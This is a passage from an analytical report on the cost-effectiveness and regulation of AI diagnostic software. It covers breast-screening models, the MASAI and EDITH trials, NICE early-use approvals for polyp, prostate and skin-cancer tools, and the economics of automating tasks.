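In Singapore, screening with AI alone costs more than screening with two radiologists, although each mammogram is SGD 30 cheaper to read. Over some 38,600 mammograms, the cheaper reading saves nearly SGD 1.2 million before discounting. But false positives rise from 1,761 to 4,096, and following them up and treating the extra cancers detected costs more than the cheaper reading saves. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with CAD in the CADET II trial.

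The choice of comparator also changes how cost-effective AI alone appears. Goh and colleagues reported that it costs SGD 18,743 per additional QALY compared with two radiologists. But one radiologist plus AI is cheaper and better than two radiologists, so it is the relevant comparator if a programme could use it. Compared with that option, AI alone costs about SGD 29,700 per additional QALY. Both figures are below the study's threshold of SGD 50,000, so AI alone has the highest net monetary benefit of the three options. Goh and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping a radiologist because of the burden of false alarms and the legal and ethical problems of leaving the decision to software.

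The accuracy figures for the Singapore comparator also deserve some doubt. The model assumes a sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity of 95.4% for two consultants, compared with 71.5% and 96.8% for one radiologist plus AI. But when 17 radiologists at Singapore's National University Hospital read 500 mammograms with and without AI, the consultants were about as accurate either way, and only the trainees clearly improved. If AI adds little to a consultant's reading, replacing the other consultant with it may not bring the gain that the model predicts. Specificity also affected the result more than any other input, and changing it by 10% could turn the saving into an extra cost.

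### What the NHS could afford to pay per scan

Analysts can also calculate the highest price at which AI would still pass. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) does this for Kheiron Medical Technologies' product Mia, as a replacement for the second NHS reader. Kheiron supplied the price, £4.72 per scan plus £35,000 for setup. A human reading cost £5.90. In a study of stored mammograms from Britain and Hungary, Mia had been slightly less sensitive than standard practice (75.1% against 76.1%) and slightly more specific (97.3% against 97.0%).

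Mia saved £4.89 per woman over a lifetime, but each woman lost an average of 0.00011 QALYs, about an hour of full health. It passed at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, but in only 54% of simulations. Its break-even price was £5.50 per scan.

The break-even health loss in this model is 0.00024 QALYs, or about two hours of full health, compared with roughly three days for AI alone in Hill and Roadevin's model. Because so little money is at stake, accuracy can decide the result. When Vargas-Palacios and colleagues set the AI's sensitivity and specificity both a few percentage points below the human readers', the AI failed the test even when it was free.

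Raising Mia's specificity to 99% increased the highest acceptable price to £8.85, while raising its sensitivity by nearly five points made almost no difference. One reason is that fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer. Among 10,000 women, an extra percentage point of specificity spares about 100 a needless recall, while an extra point of sensitivity finds less than one more cancer. Finding a cancer matters far more than avoiding a recall, but the model was also too imprecise to measure a benefit that small. The higher sensitivity produced no additional QALYs, which suggests that random differences between simulated women hid the effect. A company using this model to set its price would have more reason to reduce needless recalls than to find more cancers.

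In November 2026, Wild, Yi and colleagues at the consultancy Adelphi Values PROVE presented a newer pricing model at ISPOR Europe, a conference of health economists. Their model, *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, also replaced the second reader with AI. In the main analysis, AI was more sensitive than the human reader it replaced. It saved £8.19 and added 0.0021 QALYs per woman, and prevented 24 cancer deaths per 100,000 women. Reading was only 11p cheaper per scan, so nearly all the benefit came from better accuracy.

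Wild and colleagues then varied sensitivity from 80% to 100% and specificity from 90% to 100%, under two opposite assumptions about the extra cancers.

| | Every extra cancer found means one fewer interval cancer | Extra cancers found do not reduce interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Implied share of extra cancers that are overdiagnosed | 0% | 100% |
| Highest justified price per scan at the lower performance levels | £1.37 | £2.45 |
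| Highest justified price per scan at the higher performance levels | £129.41 | £162.61 |
| Effect of higher specificity | Raises the price | Raises the price |
| Effect of higher sensitivity | Raises the price | Lowers the price |

Under the second assumption, every extra cancer the AI detects is overdiagnosed, so a very sensitive AI becomes uneconomic. The highest price, £162.61, also comes from this scenario, probably because it applies to software that raises few false alarms but is not especially sensitive. Wild and colleagues conclude that companies need more evidence about interval cancers before they can justify charging more for sensitivity.

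These maximum prices also depend on the threshold, which Wild and colleagues set at £35,000 per QALY. Their main results imply that the NHS could pay up to roughly £20 per scan at that threshold, but about £14 at £20,000 (assuming that every woman attends all seven appointments, and discounting later payments). NICE's programme for devices and software still uses the lower range. At the maximum price for any threshold, the seller receives the full value of the improvement, so the NHS population is no healthier overall than if the programme had kept two readers.

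### What MASAI found about interval cancers

The best evidence on which assumption is right comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading, and left 19 out of the analysis. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and all of them could see the areas the software had marked. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group than in the standard group.

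The table combines these results with the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
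| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues had decided to count AI as non-inferior if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because 18% is just inside the 20% margin, AI passed. The 12% difference amounts to 11 women and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), though news reports described it as a reduction. The result also doesn't rule out a modest increase. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, and at Swedish rates an 18% rise would mean some 670 more interval cancers among them.

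The counts of cancers found are more informative about the economic models. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Lyth and colleagues had assumed that each extra cancer found would mean one fewer interval cancer, so their model roughly halved the interval cancer rate. The trial's confidence interval extended only to a reduction of about a third.

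Some of the other 65 cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening appointment or later, and the women who had them may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have been overdiagnosed. The two groups of women were large and randomly chosen, so chance could explain part of the excess of 65 but probably not all of it.

The effect on the Swedish model could be large. If AI prevents only a quarter as many interval cancers as Lyth and colleagues assumed, and the saving on treatment shrinks in proportion, the remaining saving is about €15,000 per 1,000 women. Treating one cancer costs at least €12,652 in the first year, so one or two overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women over 18 rounds of screening would use up that saving. AI would then no longer save money, though it might still pass the test by improving health.

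Overdiagnosis can also make sensitivity look better than it is. Suppose all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93). Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the improvement the trial reported.

Some evidence counts against this pessimistic reading. The AI group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, without a statistical test. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones. This pattern is less reassuring than it sounds, because non-invasive cancers seldom cause symptoms between screenings. Sensitivity for them was above 90% in both groups and would have stayed high however many more of them AI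 found.

If AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group in the next round of screening. If the excess persists, overdiagnosis becomes more likely. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round and the later rate of advanced cancers. The team is also working on a cost-effectiveness analysis.

MASAI cannot show whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Women had only one AI-supported screening, and two years is too short for most deaths to occur. The trial is also too small. The 24 deaths prevented per 100,000 women in the model by Wild and colleagues would be about 13 in a group the size of MASAI's, spread over decades and after seven rounds of screening. For all these models, analysts therefore project deaths by combining the stage at which AI finds cancers with survival rates for each stage.

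The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement it tested, in which at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### Tests of AI in the NHS

Two studies in *Nature Cancer* tested AI on British mammograms. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026) describes the larger one, which evaluated Google's system in three parts. In the first part, researchers ran the software on 115,973 stored mammograms from 2015 and 2016. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and flagged about 25% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. The researchers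 calculated that using AI as the second reader would reduce human reading by 32%.

The gain from 7.54 to 9.33 is relative to one human reader. The NHS uses two, so AI would not necessarily find 24% more cancers than the NHS finds now.

When AI flags a mammogram that the human reader clears, a third reading, called arbitration, settles the disagreement. Arbitration therefore determines how many of the interval cancers that AI flags it can prevent. If the arbitrator overrules a correct flag, perhaps because the tumour is still too faint for a person to recognise, the woman gets a normal result and her cancer appears later. In the model by Wild and colleagues, an AI that finds cancers without reducing interval cancers is worth less the more sensitive it is, which makes arbitration important to its cost-effectiveness. In another part of the Google study, which used data from 50,000 women, AI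 performed about as well as human arbitrators. Fiona Gilbert, one of the researchers, calls this work "very important" in Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

The remaining part was the live test on 9,266 women's mammograms at 12 London sites, in which the researchers had to reset the cut-off. The software took 17.7 minutes on average to deliver an assessment, while the first human reader took just over two days, nearly all of which would have been waiting time.

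The other study used nearly 11,000 mammograms from NHS Grampian in Scotland. Labmate Online's *AI boosts breast cancer detection by over 10%, study shows* reports that Mia increased cancer detection by 10.4%, could cut radiologists' workload by more than 30%, and could shorten the wait for results from 14 days to 3. At usual British detection rates, a 10.4% increase in a sample this size would be only eight or nine additional cancers. The researchers compared 17 ways of using the software, and the most successful replaced one human reader with AI and also used AI as an additional safeguard. Because it was the best of 17, its result is likely to look better than it would in a new test.

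### The demand for a prospective trial

From 2021, the UK National Screening Committee insisted on prospective evidence before it would support AI readers, which meant results from women attending for screening and not only from stored mammograms. Google's live test supports this caution, because a cut-off that had worked on stored images flagged too many women.

The committee's demand led to EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). When the government announced the trial in 2025, BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave its starting date as April. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the news agency Xinhua that recruitment began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The researchers expect nearly 700,000 women to take part at 30 sites. Gilbert, who led the CADET II trial of the older software almost twenty years earlier, leads the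 study with Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick. The £10 million comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Research, and the University of Warwick's *EDITH* page names the institute's Health Technology Assessment Programme as the source.

The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry lists three groups: one in which AI replaces the second reader, one in which it sorts mammograms by risk, much as in MASAI, and one that keeps double reading. The researchers will compare cost-effectiveness as well as health outcomes, and the results could replace some of the guesswork in the models. British analysts' estimates of the cost of a human reading have so far ranged from £1.18 to £25.11.

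EDITH should be more precise than MASAI. If the researchers divide the planned 660,000 women equally, each group will have about 220,000, four times as many as in MASAI, and the margin of error on interval cancers will be about half as wide. Comparisons between the five AI products will be less precise. Splitting each AI group equally among the products would give each product about 44,000 women per group, fewer than each MASAI group had.

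Recruitment is due to last three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and the NHS leaves three years between screening appointments, so the last women to join would not complete their follow-up for interval cancers until about 2032. Results on cancer detection, recalls and reading time will be available much sooner, and the NHS may face pressure to act on them.

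EDITH will not test AI alone, the option that ranked first in Hill and Roadevin's model, because at least one radiologist will read every mammogram in the trial. Zhang reports a University of Cambridge announcement that the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the present system. That condition is stricter than the economic test, which a cheaper but slightly less effective product can pass.

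In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment for the trial but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to reduce delays for patients.

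## Approval for use while the evidence is still being collected

The NHS is testing AI readers for breast screening in a randomised trial, EDITH, before it decides whether to replace one of its two human readers. NICE lets hospitals start using many other AI products earlier. After an early-use assessment, the NHS can use a product for a few years while the company collects the missing evidence. NICE started these assessments in 2022 under the name "early value assessment". NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026) describes them as a rapid way to assess products that could meet a national need but require further evidence.

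### From topic to conditional approval

NHS England and other organisations propose topics, and a NICE board chooses among them. Lovell and colleagues, whose group had carried out five of these assessments by 2025, say the candidates are usually low-risk, such as digital additions to rehabilitation or talking therapy. They warn that a low-risk product used by very many people can carry as much total risk as a high-risk product used by few.

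NICE staff then write a scope that names the products, the patients and the comparator. A single assessment can include up to 14 products. An external assessment group, independent of NICE and the companies, has nine weeks to review the evidence and work out the costs. Companies can send in studies but don't have to.

With only nine weeks, the assessors take shortcuts. *Methods used in early value assessments for NICE* (Johnson, Orozco-Leal and colleagues, 2025) examined the 17 reports available by July 2024. In 11 of them, one person selected the studies. Only seven included or planned a formal appraisal of study quality, which NICE does not require. A committee may therefore see an accuracy figure without any systematic judgement of how far bias could have affected it.

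The economic analysis is often just as limited. Lovell and colleagues looked at nine assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025. In four, the assessors built or adapted an economic model. Of the other five, two compared only costs, one described costs and outcomes in words, and two outlined a model without calculating any results. Sometimes the assessors don't know the price, because the NHS negotiates it afterwards. They can then calculate the highest price at which the product would pass the cost-effectiveness test.

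Lovell and colleagues consider these quick models good enough to identify clear successes and failures, but not to decide borderline cases. They also point out that a company has a strong incentive to charge the most the NHS would pay, which makes any carefully priced product a borderline case.

For each product, the committee can allow NHS use for a limited period, restrict the product to research, or reject it. NICE lists the gaps in the evidence, labels each one "essential" or "supportive", and writes a plan for filling them. The company has six months to report how it will fill them, and then sends NICE an update every year. At the end of the limited period, usually three years, the company submits its results and NICE decides whether the NHS should use the product routinely.

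### How often products get through

In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, prepared for a conference in November 2026, NICE staff Harmala, Unwin and colleagues counted 236 digital products across 33 evaluations. The products included phone apps and websites as well as AI. Of the 33 evaluations, 28 (85%) used the early-use process. NICE had published 27 evaluations, and 23 of those (85%) recommended some or all of the products, either conditionally or for routine use.

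The most common essential gap was in the evidence of effectiveness, and it appeared in 15 evaluations (56%). Either nobody had compared the product properly with existing care, or the studies were too short. If both percentages refer to the 27 published evaluations, at least 11 evaluations had this gap and still recommended a product.

The 85% approval rate includes every evaluation that allowed at least one product, so it can make the process look laxer than it is. Wong and McArthur's *Learning While Using* reviewed 12 early assessments from June 2025 to June 2026. NICE allowed at least one product in 11 of them, but only 41 of the 89 products overall (46%). NICE also chooses topics because they look promising, so one would expect fewer outright failures than among all the products on sale.

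Only one assessment approved no products. It covered AI that helps analyse echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) in people with heart failure. Wong and McArthur do not give the committee's reasons, but they report that NICE's usual concerns across the 12 assessments were too few comparisons with existing care, doubt about whether results would carry over to the NHS, and unclear effects on costs. They also think NICE now asks more openly whether the NHS can use a product safely while these questions remain unsettled. By that standard, the echocardiography committee was not satisfied that the NHS could safely use any of the products in the meantime. One possible difficulty is that much of an echocardiogram report consists of measurements. A doctor can glance at a highlighted spot on an image and dismiss it, but may have to repeat a measurement to check it, which uses up the time the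 software saved.

### Bowel polyps: finding more, but mostly small ones

NICE's decision on software that detects bowel polyps is based on much better evidence than most early assessments have. The software went through the diagnostics programme, where the assessors reviewed 70 studies, most of them randomised trials. During a colonoscopy, a specialist looks for polyps (small growths in the bowel) with a camera on a flexible tube, and the software marks possible polyps on the live picture. Polyps are removed because some, especially the kind called adenomas, can turn into cancer.

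NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (March 2026), allowed six of ten products to be used for four years. Trials had shown that endoscopists using these six found at least one adenoma in a larger share of colonoscopies, but the extra adenomas were mostly small. No product showed a statistically significant improvement in detecting large or advanced adenomas, or sessile serrated lesions, another type of polyp that can become cancerous and is harder to see.

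One clinical expert told the committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer. At that rate, removing 1,000 more of them would prevent at most one case. Earlier research had linked higher adenoma detection to fewer later cancers, but the experts pointed out that it predated AI. Endoscopists probably found more adenomas then by examining the bowel more thoroughly, which would have revealed dangerous polyps as well as harmless ones, whereas software can only mark what the camera already shows.

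The economic model was inconclusive because the assessors used the detection rate as a proxy for sensitivity. For products without separate figures for advanced adenomas, they applied one overall improvement to all adenomas, which probably overstated the benefit. The model also left out the cost of follow-up colonoscopies for people with several small polyps. All nine products in the model were cost-effective on the average estimates, and eight of them both saved money and improved health. But the differences were so small that each product had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

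The committee allowed only six products. Three of the others had not clearly improved detection. The assessors left the fourth, ENDOANGEL, out of the model because they had no price for it, and the committee restricted it to research. CADDIE had been in the same position in NICE's draft of the same title (2025), published four months earlier. The draft's summary also described the clinical evidence for CADDIE as limited, but the detailed discussion gave only the missing price as a reason for not allowing it. By March the assessors had cost data for CADDIE, and the committee allowed it, although the discussion of how well the products detect polyps had hardly changed.

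NICE restricted the software to research for people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, because many trials had left them out. It also allowed only research use of a function that predicts whether a polyp is dangerous, partly because some products classed sessile serrated lesions as unimportant. For everyone else, the software may only assist an endoscopist, and it must have regulatory approval and pass NHS England's own checks on digital products.

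The committee discussed whether endoscopists might come to rely on the software, as radiologists may have done with CAD. Experts described studies abroad in which detection fell below its original level after hospitals removed the AI. A large NHS study had also measured detection before, during and after the use of one product. The committee drew no firm conclusion, because a change in the patients could also have caused a fall in detection.

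By 2030 the companies have to report adenoma detection by size and type, changes in how doctors manage patients, and how many people develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. The last of these matters most, and the committee acknowledged that it needs long follow-up. The experts knew of only one study, of one product, that was already collecting this data, so four years may not be enough for the other five products.

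### Prostate scans: accurate alone, untested in routine use

NICE published draft guidance on AI for prostate MRI on 23 October 2026. It proposed letting the NHS use five products for two years and restricting two others to research, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*. The software highlights areas of a scan that might contain cancer, and a radiologist still reviews every scan. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that NICE's committee sees the most promise in places without specialist radiologists, but wants to know how the products perform in routine NHS practice. The article, dated 2 December, still calls the guidance a draft, but also says NICE recommended the products "following" the two-year period, which has not yet begun.

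One of the five, Prostate Intelligence (Pi), has had the kind of validation a careful buyer would want. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* describes a test of Pi on 252 patients at six sites, with scanners from two manufacturers. About 31% of the patients had a cancer of at least intermediate grade.

| | Pi alone | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 67% | 73% |
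| Such cancers missed, out of about 78 | About 4 | About 1 |
| Other patients flagged, out of about 174 | About 57 | About 47 |

The researchers judged Pi non-inferior because they had accepted a difference in performance of up to 10%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Pi. Patients with a negative scan and no biopsy counted as free of cancer. If the radiologists' own readings determined which scans were negative, a cancer that they missed and Pi flagged would have counted as a correct reading for them and a false alarm for Pi. The study tested Pi on its own, but the NHS would use it to help a radiologist. The record of CAD suggests that a radiologist using software can do worse than you would expect from either the radiologists' results or the software's.

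Cost comes into this decision mainly as savings that have yet to be shown. NICE's page about the project says that scans take a long time to read, that radiologists are scarce, and that inaccurate readings lead to unnecessary biopsies and repeat scans. The assessors' protocol, by McCool, Varghese and colleagues (2026), includes the question of whether the software is a cost-effective use of NHS resources. But the companies must now measure the number of biopsies, the waiting time for a diagnosis and the effect on radiologists' workload, along with accuracy and patients' outcomes. Two years should be enough to measure biopsies and waiting times, but it is too short to find out whether fewer men die, since prostate cancer usually develops slowly.

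In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist at Queen Mary University of London, also stressed that promising performance on scans is different from evidence that patients do better. Rajan wanted to know whether the software would reduce the overdiagnosis of slow-growing tumours or add to it.

Some hospitals probably did not wait for NICE. Four days after NICE selected the topic, Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) reported a pilot of Pi at up to 15 hospitals, funded by NHS England.

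### Skin cancer: no doctor for the cases the software clears

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, checks for skin cancer in close-up photographs of moles and other marks on people whom a GP has referred urgently. It carries a different kind of risk because it can clear a harmless-looking mark without a dermatologist reading the case. In 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years and restricted a second product, Moleanalyzer pro, to research.

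DERM's appeal is economic, because most people referred urgently do not have cancer and dermatologists are in short supply. But NICE had no calculated cost-effectiveness result for it. Lovell and colleagues list this assessment as one of two in which the assessors only outlined a model. The diagnostics committee later kept ENDOANGEL out of ordinary NHS use partly because nobody could estimate its cost-effectiveness, while DERM went into use without such an estimate. DERM went through the early-use procedure, which explicitly permits an outline, and ENDOANGEL went through a different one. Even so, ENDOANGEL faced the stricter economic requirement although an endoscopist watches while it works.

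If software misses a polyp or something on a prostate scan, the endoscopist or radiologist may still see it. A dermatologist sees the people DERM flags, which protects them from its false alarms, but no specialist looks at a cancer that DERM has cleared. DERM's sensitivity therefore matters most, and hospitals can measure it only by following up the people they sent home.

If 6% of the people referred have skin cancer, software with a sensitivity of 97% would clear 18 people with cancer out of every 10,000 referred, and software with a sensitivity of 95% would clear 30. A study would need about 800 cancers, and so more than 13,000 patients, to distinguish reliably between those two sensitivities. Such a study is feasible within three years if hospitals trace everyone the software has cleared. If they trace only the people who come back with a problem, the software will look safer than it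 is. Evidence is needed most for people with black or brown skin, who were poorly represented in the early studies.

### "Only in research" and "approval with research"

Health economists distinguish two ways of handling a promising product with weak evidence. Under "only in research", the health service provides it only to patients in a study. "Approval with research", which includes NICE's early-use approvals, lets any suitable patient have it while a study goes on. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) set out a theory of when each is right in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*. They start with the ordinary economic test, then ask whether researchers could still do the necessary study after approval and whether approval would commit the health service to costs it can't recover. A product may pass the economic test and still be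 better restricted to research.

Suppose a hospital is considering AI software with a useful life of five years. The software is equally likely to be good, with a net monetary benefit of £100,000 a year, or bad, with a net loss of £40,000 a year. A study would show which within two years. The hospital must also pay a set-up cost for training and computer systems, and it loses that money if it later drops the software. The table gives the average result over five years, excluding the cost of the study and any benefit to the patients who take part.

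| | Set-up cost £50,000 | Set-up cost £150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now, complete the study, drop the software if it is bad | £160,000 | £60,000 |
| Only in research for two years, then buy the software if it is good | £125,000 | £75,000 |
| Approve now, but nobody completes the study | £100,000 | £0 |

With the lower set-up cost, approval with research is best, because patients get two years of benefit that they would otherwise have missed. With the higher cost, the hospital does better to wait, although approval with research still has a positive value and would pass an ordinary economic test. The comparison between the first two rows comes down to one sum:

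Gain from early use = expected net benefit during the study − (chance of dropping the product × set-up cost)

That is £60,000 minus £25,000 in the first case, and £60,000 minus £75,000 in the second.

The bottom row is the worst in both columns. Early use is worthwhile only if someone finishes the study and the hospital acts on the result, and approval can make both less likely. Once a product is in general use, patients and doctors may refuse to have it assigned at random. Hospitals that would have served as the comparison group start buying it too. A company already selling its product also has less to gain from a trial that might end those sales.

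Set-up costs are a problem for AI. Lovell and colleagues mention training, links to existing hospital systems and maintenance, and add that removing a product can cost still more. NICE has no guidance on how to estimate these costs. But in its polyp guidance, it reminds hospitals that the recommendation may change after four years and that they should consider this when negotiating contracts. A short contract lets hospitals recover more of the cost.

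There are also good arguments for early approval. Some of the missing evidence concerns routine NHS use, so nobody can collect it until that use begins. Waiting also harms patients if the product works. Lovell and colleagues describe the choice as one about who bears the risk. If NICE waits for firm evidence, the company bears the financial risk, and patients lose out only if the product works. Early approval shifts the risk to NHS patients, including those whose care the NHS could have improved with the same money.

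By this reasoning, the polyp software is a reasonable candidate for early use, since an endoscopist checks its work and the trials show no serious harm. But widespread use could spoil the study it most needs, on later cancers, by leaving too few hospitals without the software for comparison. NICE could reduce that problem by having hospitals start at different times, in random order. NICE's evidence plans rely mostly on data from routine use instead of new randomised trials.

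### Whether the promised evidence arrives

No early assessment had reached the end of its evidence period when Lovell and colleagues published their review in October 2025. They had found 21 assessments by May 2025, and 19 of them recommended a product for use while the company collected evidence. Seventeen had a written plan. Eleven of those plans gave the companies three years, three gave two years, one gave four, and two set no time limit. The first results were therefore due in 2026. The November 2025 count by Harmala and colleagues combines conditional and routine recommendations, so it does not show whether any product has moved from conditional to routine.

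NICE has long approved some drugs on condition that companies collect more data. Lovell and colleagues cite research showing that many companies did not fully comply, and that the data varied widely in quality and often failed to address the main uncertainties. They expect similar problems with devices, because the plans set no standard for data quality and a company that collects poor data faces little penalty beyond a higher chance of rejection at the end.

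Funding is also short. Public funders have held one £7.8 million round of grants, which paid for seven research projects. Other companies have to fund their own studies, and the results may count against them.

In a draft evidence plan for AI software, NICE tells companies to report new safety concerns, likely delays and significant changes to the software. It reserves the right to withdraw its guidance if the data come late or seem unlikely to answer the questions. Withdrawing guidance is hard once dozens of hospitals have installed a product and trained their staff. The Institute of Medicine gave a similar warning about medical technology in general just as Medicare began paying for CAD.

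In 2023, NICE assessed AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays and asked for more research before the NHS adopted it. NICE later removed one of the products, Red dot, because it was no longer available in Britain. NICE has set no fixed date to review the guidance and will do so only if new evidence seems likely to change the recommendations.

Meanwhile, in June 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care announced a separate £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, with chest X-rays as one of its priorities. The hospitals that won funding are supposed to evaluate the software as they use it and fill the evidence gaps that NICE identified. In practice this is approval with research, although NICE did not give the approval.

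### A full appraisal for some devices

In 2026 NICE began to carry out full technology appraisals of devices, tests and digital products as well as medicines, through the National HealthTech Access Programme (formerly the Rules Based Pathway). Medical Device Network lists its first subjects as a capsule sponge test for cancer of the oesophagus and AI for diagnosing breast and prostate cancer. The prostate products analyse biopsy samples and are separate from the MRI software. Ministers have since added tests for cancer of the womb and, as Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme* reports, AI for chest X-rays. The chest X-ray software, which got only an outline of an economic model in 2023, will now have a full appraisal.

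NICE's board proposes the topics and ministers refer them. In a March 2026 paper, NICE suggests choosing topics by considering the likely effect on costs, the strength of the evidence, and how much the product would change the way the NHS provides care. Considering the evidence at this stage should keep out products that are far from ready.

The NHS must normally fund what NICE approves through a full appraisal, whereas hospitals can ignore an early-use recommendation. If the programme keeps the normal rules for appraisals, patients' access to a product will no longer depend on whether their local hospital buys it, but a mistaken approval would quickly affect the whole country. The higher threshold for appraisals might also apply, which would favour AI that improves health over AI that only saves money.

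NICE has kept to its plan for the biopsy software and is having assessors examine both clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness. One respondent in NICE's *Consultation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026) considers early assessment and technical validation more suitable, because software that only supports a pathologist mainly makes the work more reliable and consistent, and affects patients' outcomes only indirectly. Linking a small improvement in consistency to survival would take a very large study, but the polyp products show the risk of not establishing that link. They improved an intermediate measure in trial after trial, and NICE still doesn't know whether they prevent cancer.

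### Medicare payment before device approval

The United States is trying a version of early use that starts even earlier. In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO, linked to a new Medicare payment scheme called ACCESS. Under ACCESS, Medicare planned to pay care providers from July 2026 for using technology to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. Under TEMPO, the FDA can choose not to enforce some rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale, for selected digital devices used in ACCESS. In return, manufacturers collect performance data and share it with the FDA.

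NICE's early-use products need regulatory approval before the NHS can use them, so the open questions are mostly about how much good they do and at what cost. In the American pilot, Medicare payments can support the use of a device that the FDA has not yet authorised, so the evidence still to be collected may include basic data on safety and performance.

The payment is better designed than the old per-scan fee for CAD, because ACCESS makes full payment depend on how many patients reach a health target, such as lower blood pressure. But such targets reward benefits that show up quickly and are easy to measure. They would not detect a rare but serious error, such as software missing the signs of an emergency. Patients can also reach a target through improvement that would have happened without the device, because people often join a programme when their blood pressure is unusually high, and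 on average it falls afterwards even without treatment. Measuring how much of the fall the device caused requires a comparison with similar patients who do not use it.

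## What happens when the buyer's own savings are the only test

Most AI systems never go before a body like NICE. A hospital that buys software to predict which patients will deteriorate, or an insurer that buys software to review claims, usually decides alone. The simplest economic test for either buyer is to compare the price of the software with the wages or payments it would save. This test leaves out QALYs and includes mistakes only if the buyer has to pay for them.

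### Software against wages

Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have modelled how a firm applies this test. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images, and reduced the firm's decision to one condition:

Automate if: cost of a sufficiently accurate system < wages paid for the task

"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost, so the bakers keep doing them. Across American businesses, only 23% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do went to tasks that would be cheaper to automate.

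The only part of this condition that covers safety is the phrase "sufficiently accurate". Svanberg and colleagues asked people who knew each job how well a worker has to do it, then priced a system that would do it to that standard. This assumes the system and the worker perform equally well, so the test compares only their costs. NICE makes the same assumption in its cost comparison, but only once a committee is satisfied that it holds, whereas a firm needs no one's agreement.

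Making a system more accurate is expensive because it takes much more training data. The formula that Svanberg and colleagues use implies that a system needs about 2.4 times as many examples to make 10% fewer errors, and more than 300 times as many to halve its errors.

In a newer model from the same group, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate its system will be. People do whatever the software can't:

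Total cost = wages for the work people still do + cost of AI at the chosen accuracy

The firm improves the software until the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the wages it saves. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, a small system would save 80% of the labour. A larger one, trained on four times as much data with 100 times the computation, would save 91%. Because the last few percentage points cost the most, a firm often saves the most money by automating part of a task and keeping some staff for the rest.

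| Who uses each system | Pay for vision tasks: fully automated | Partly automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

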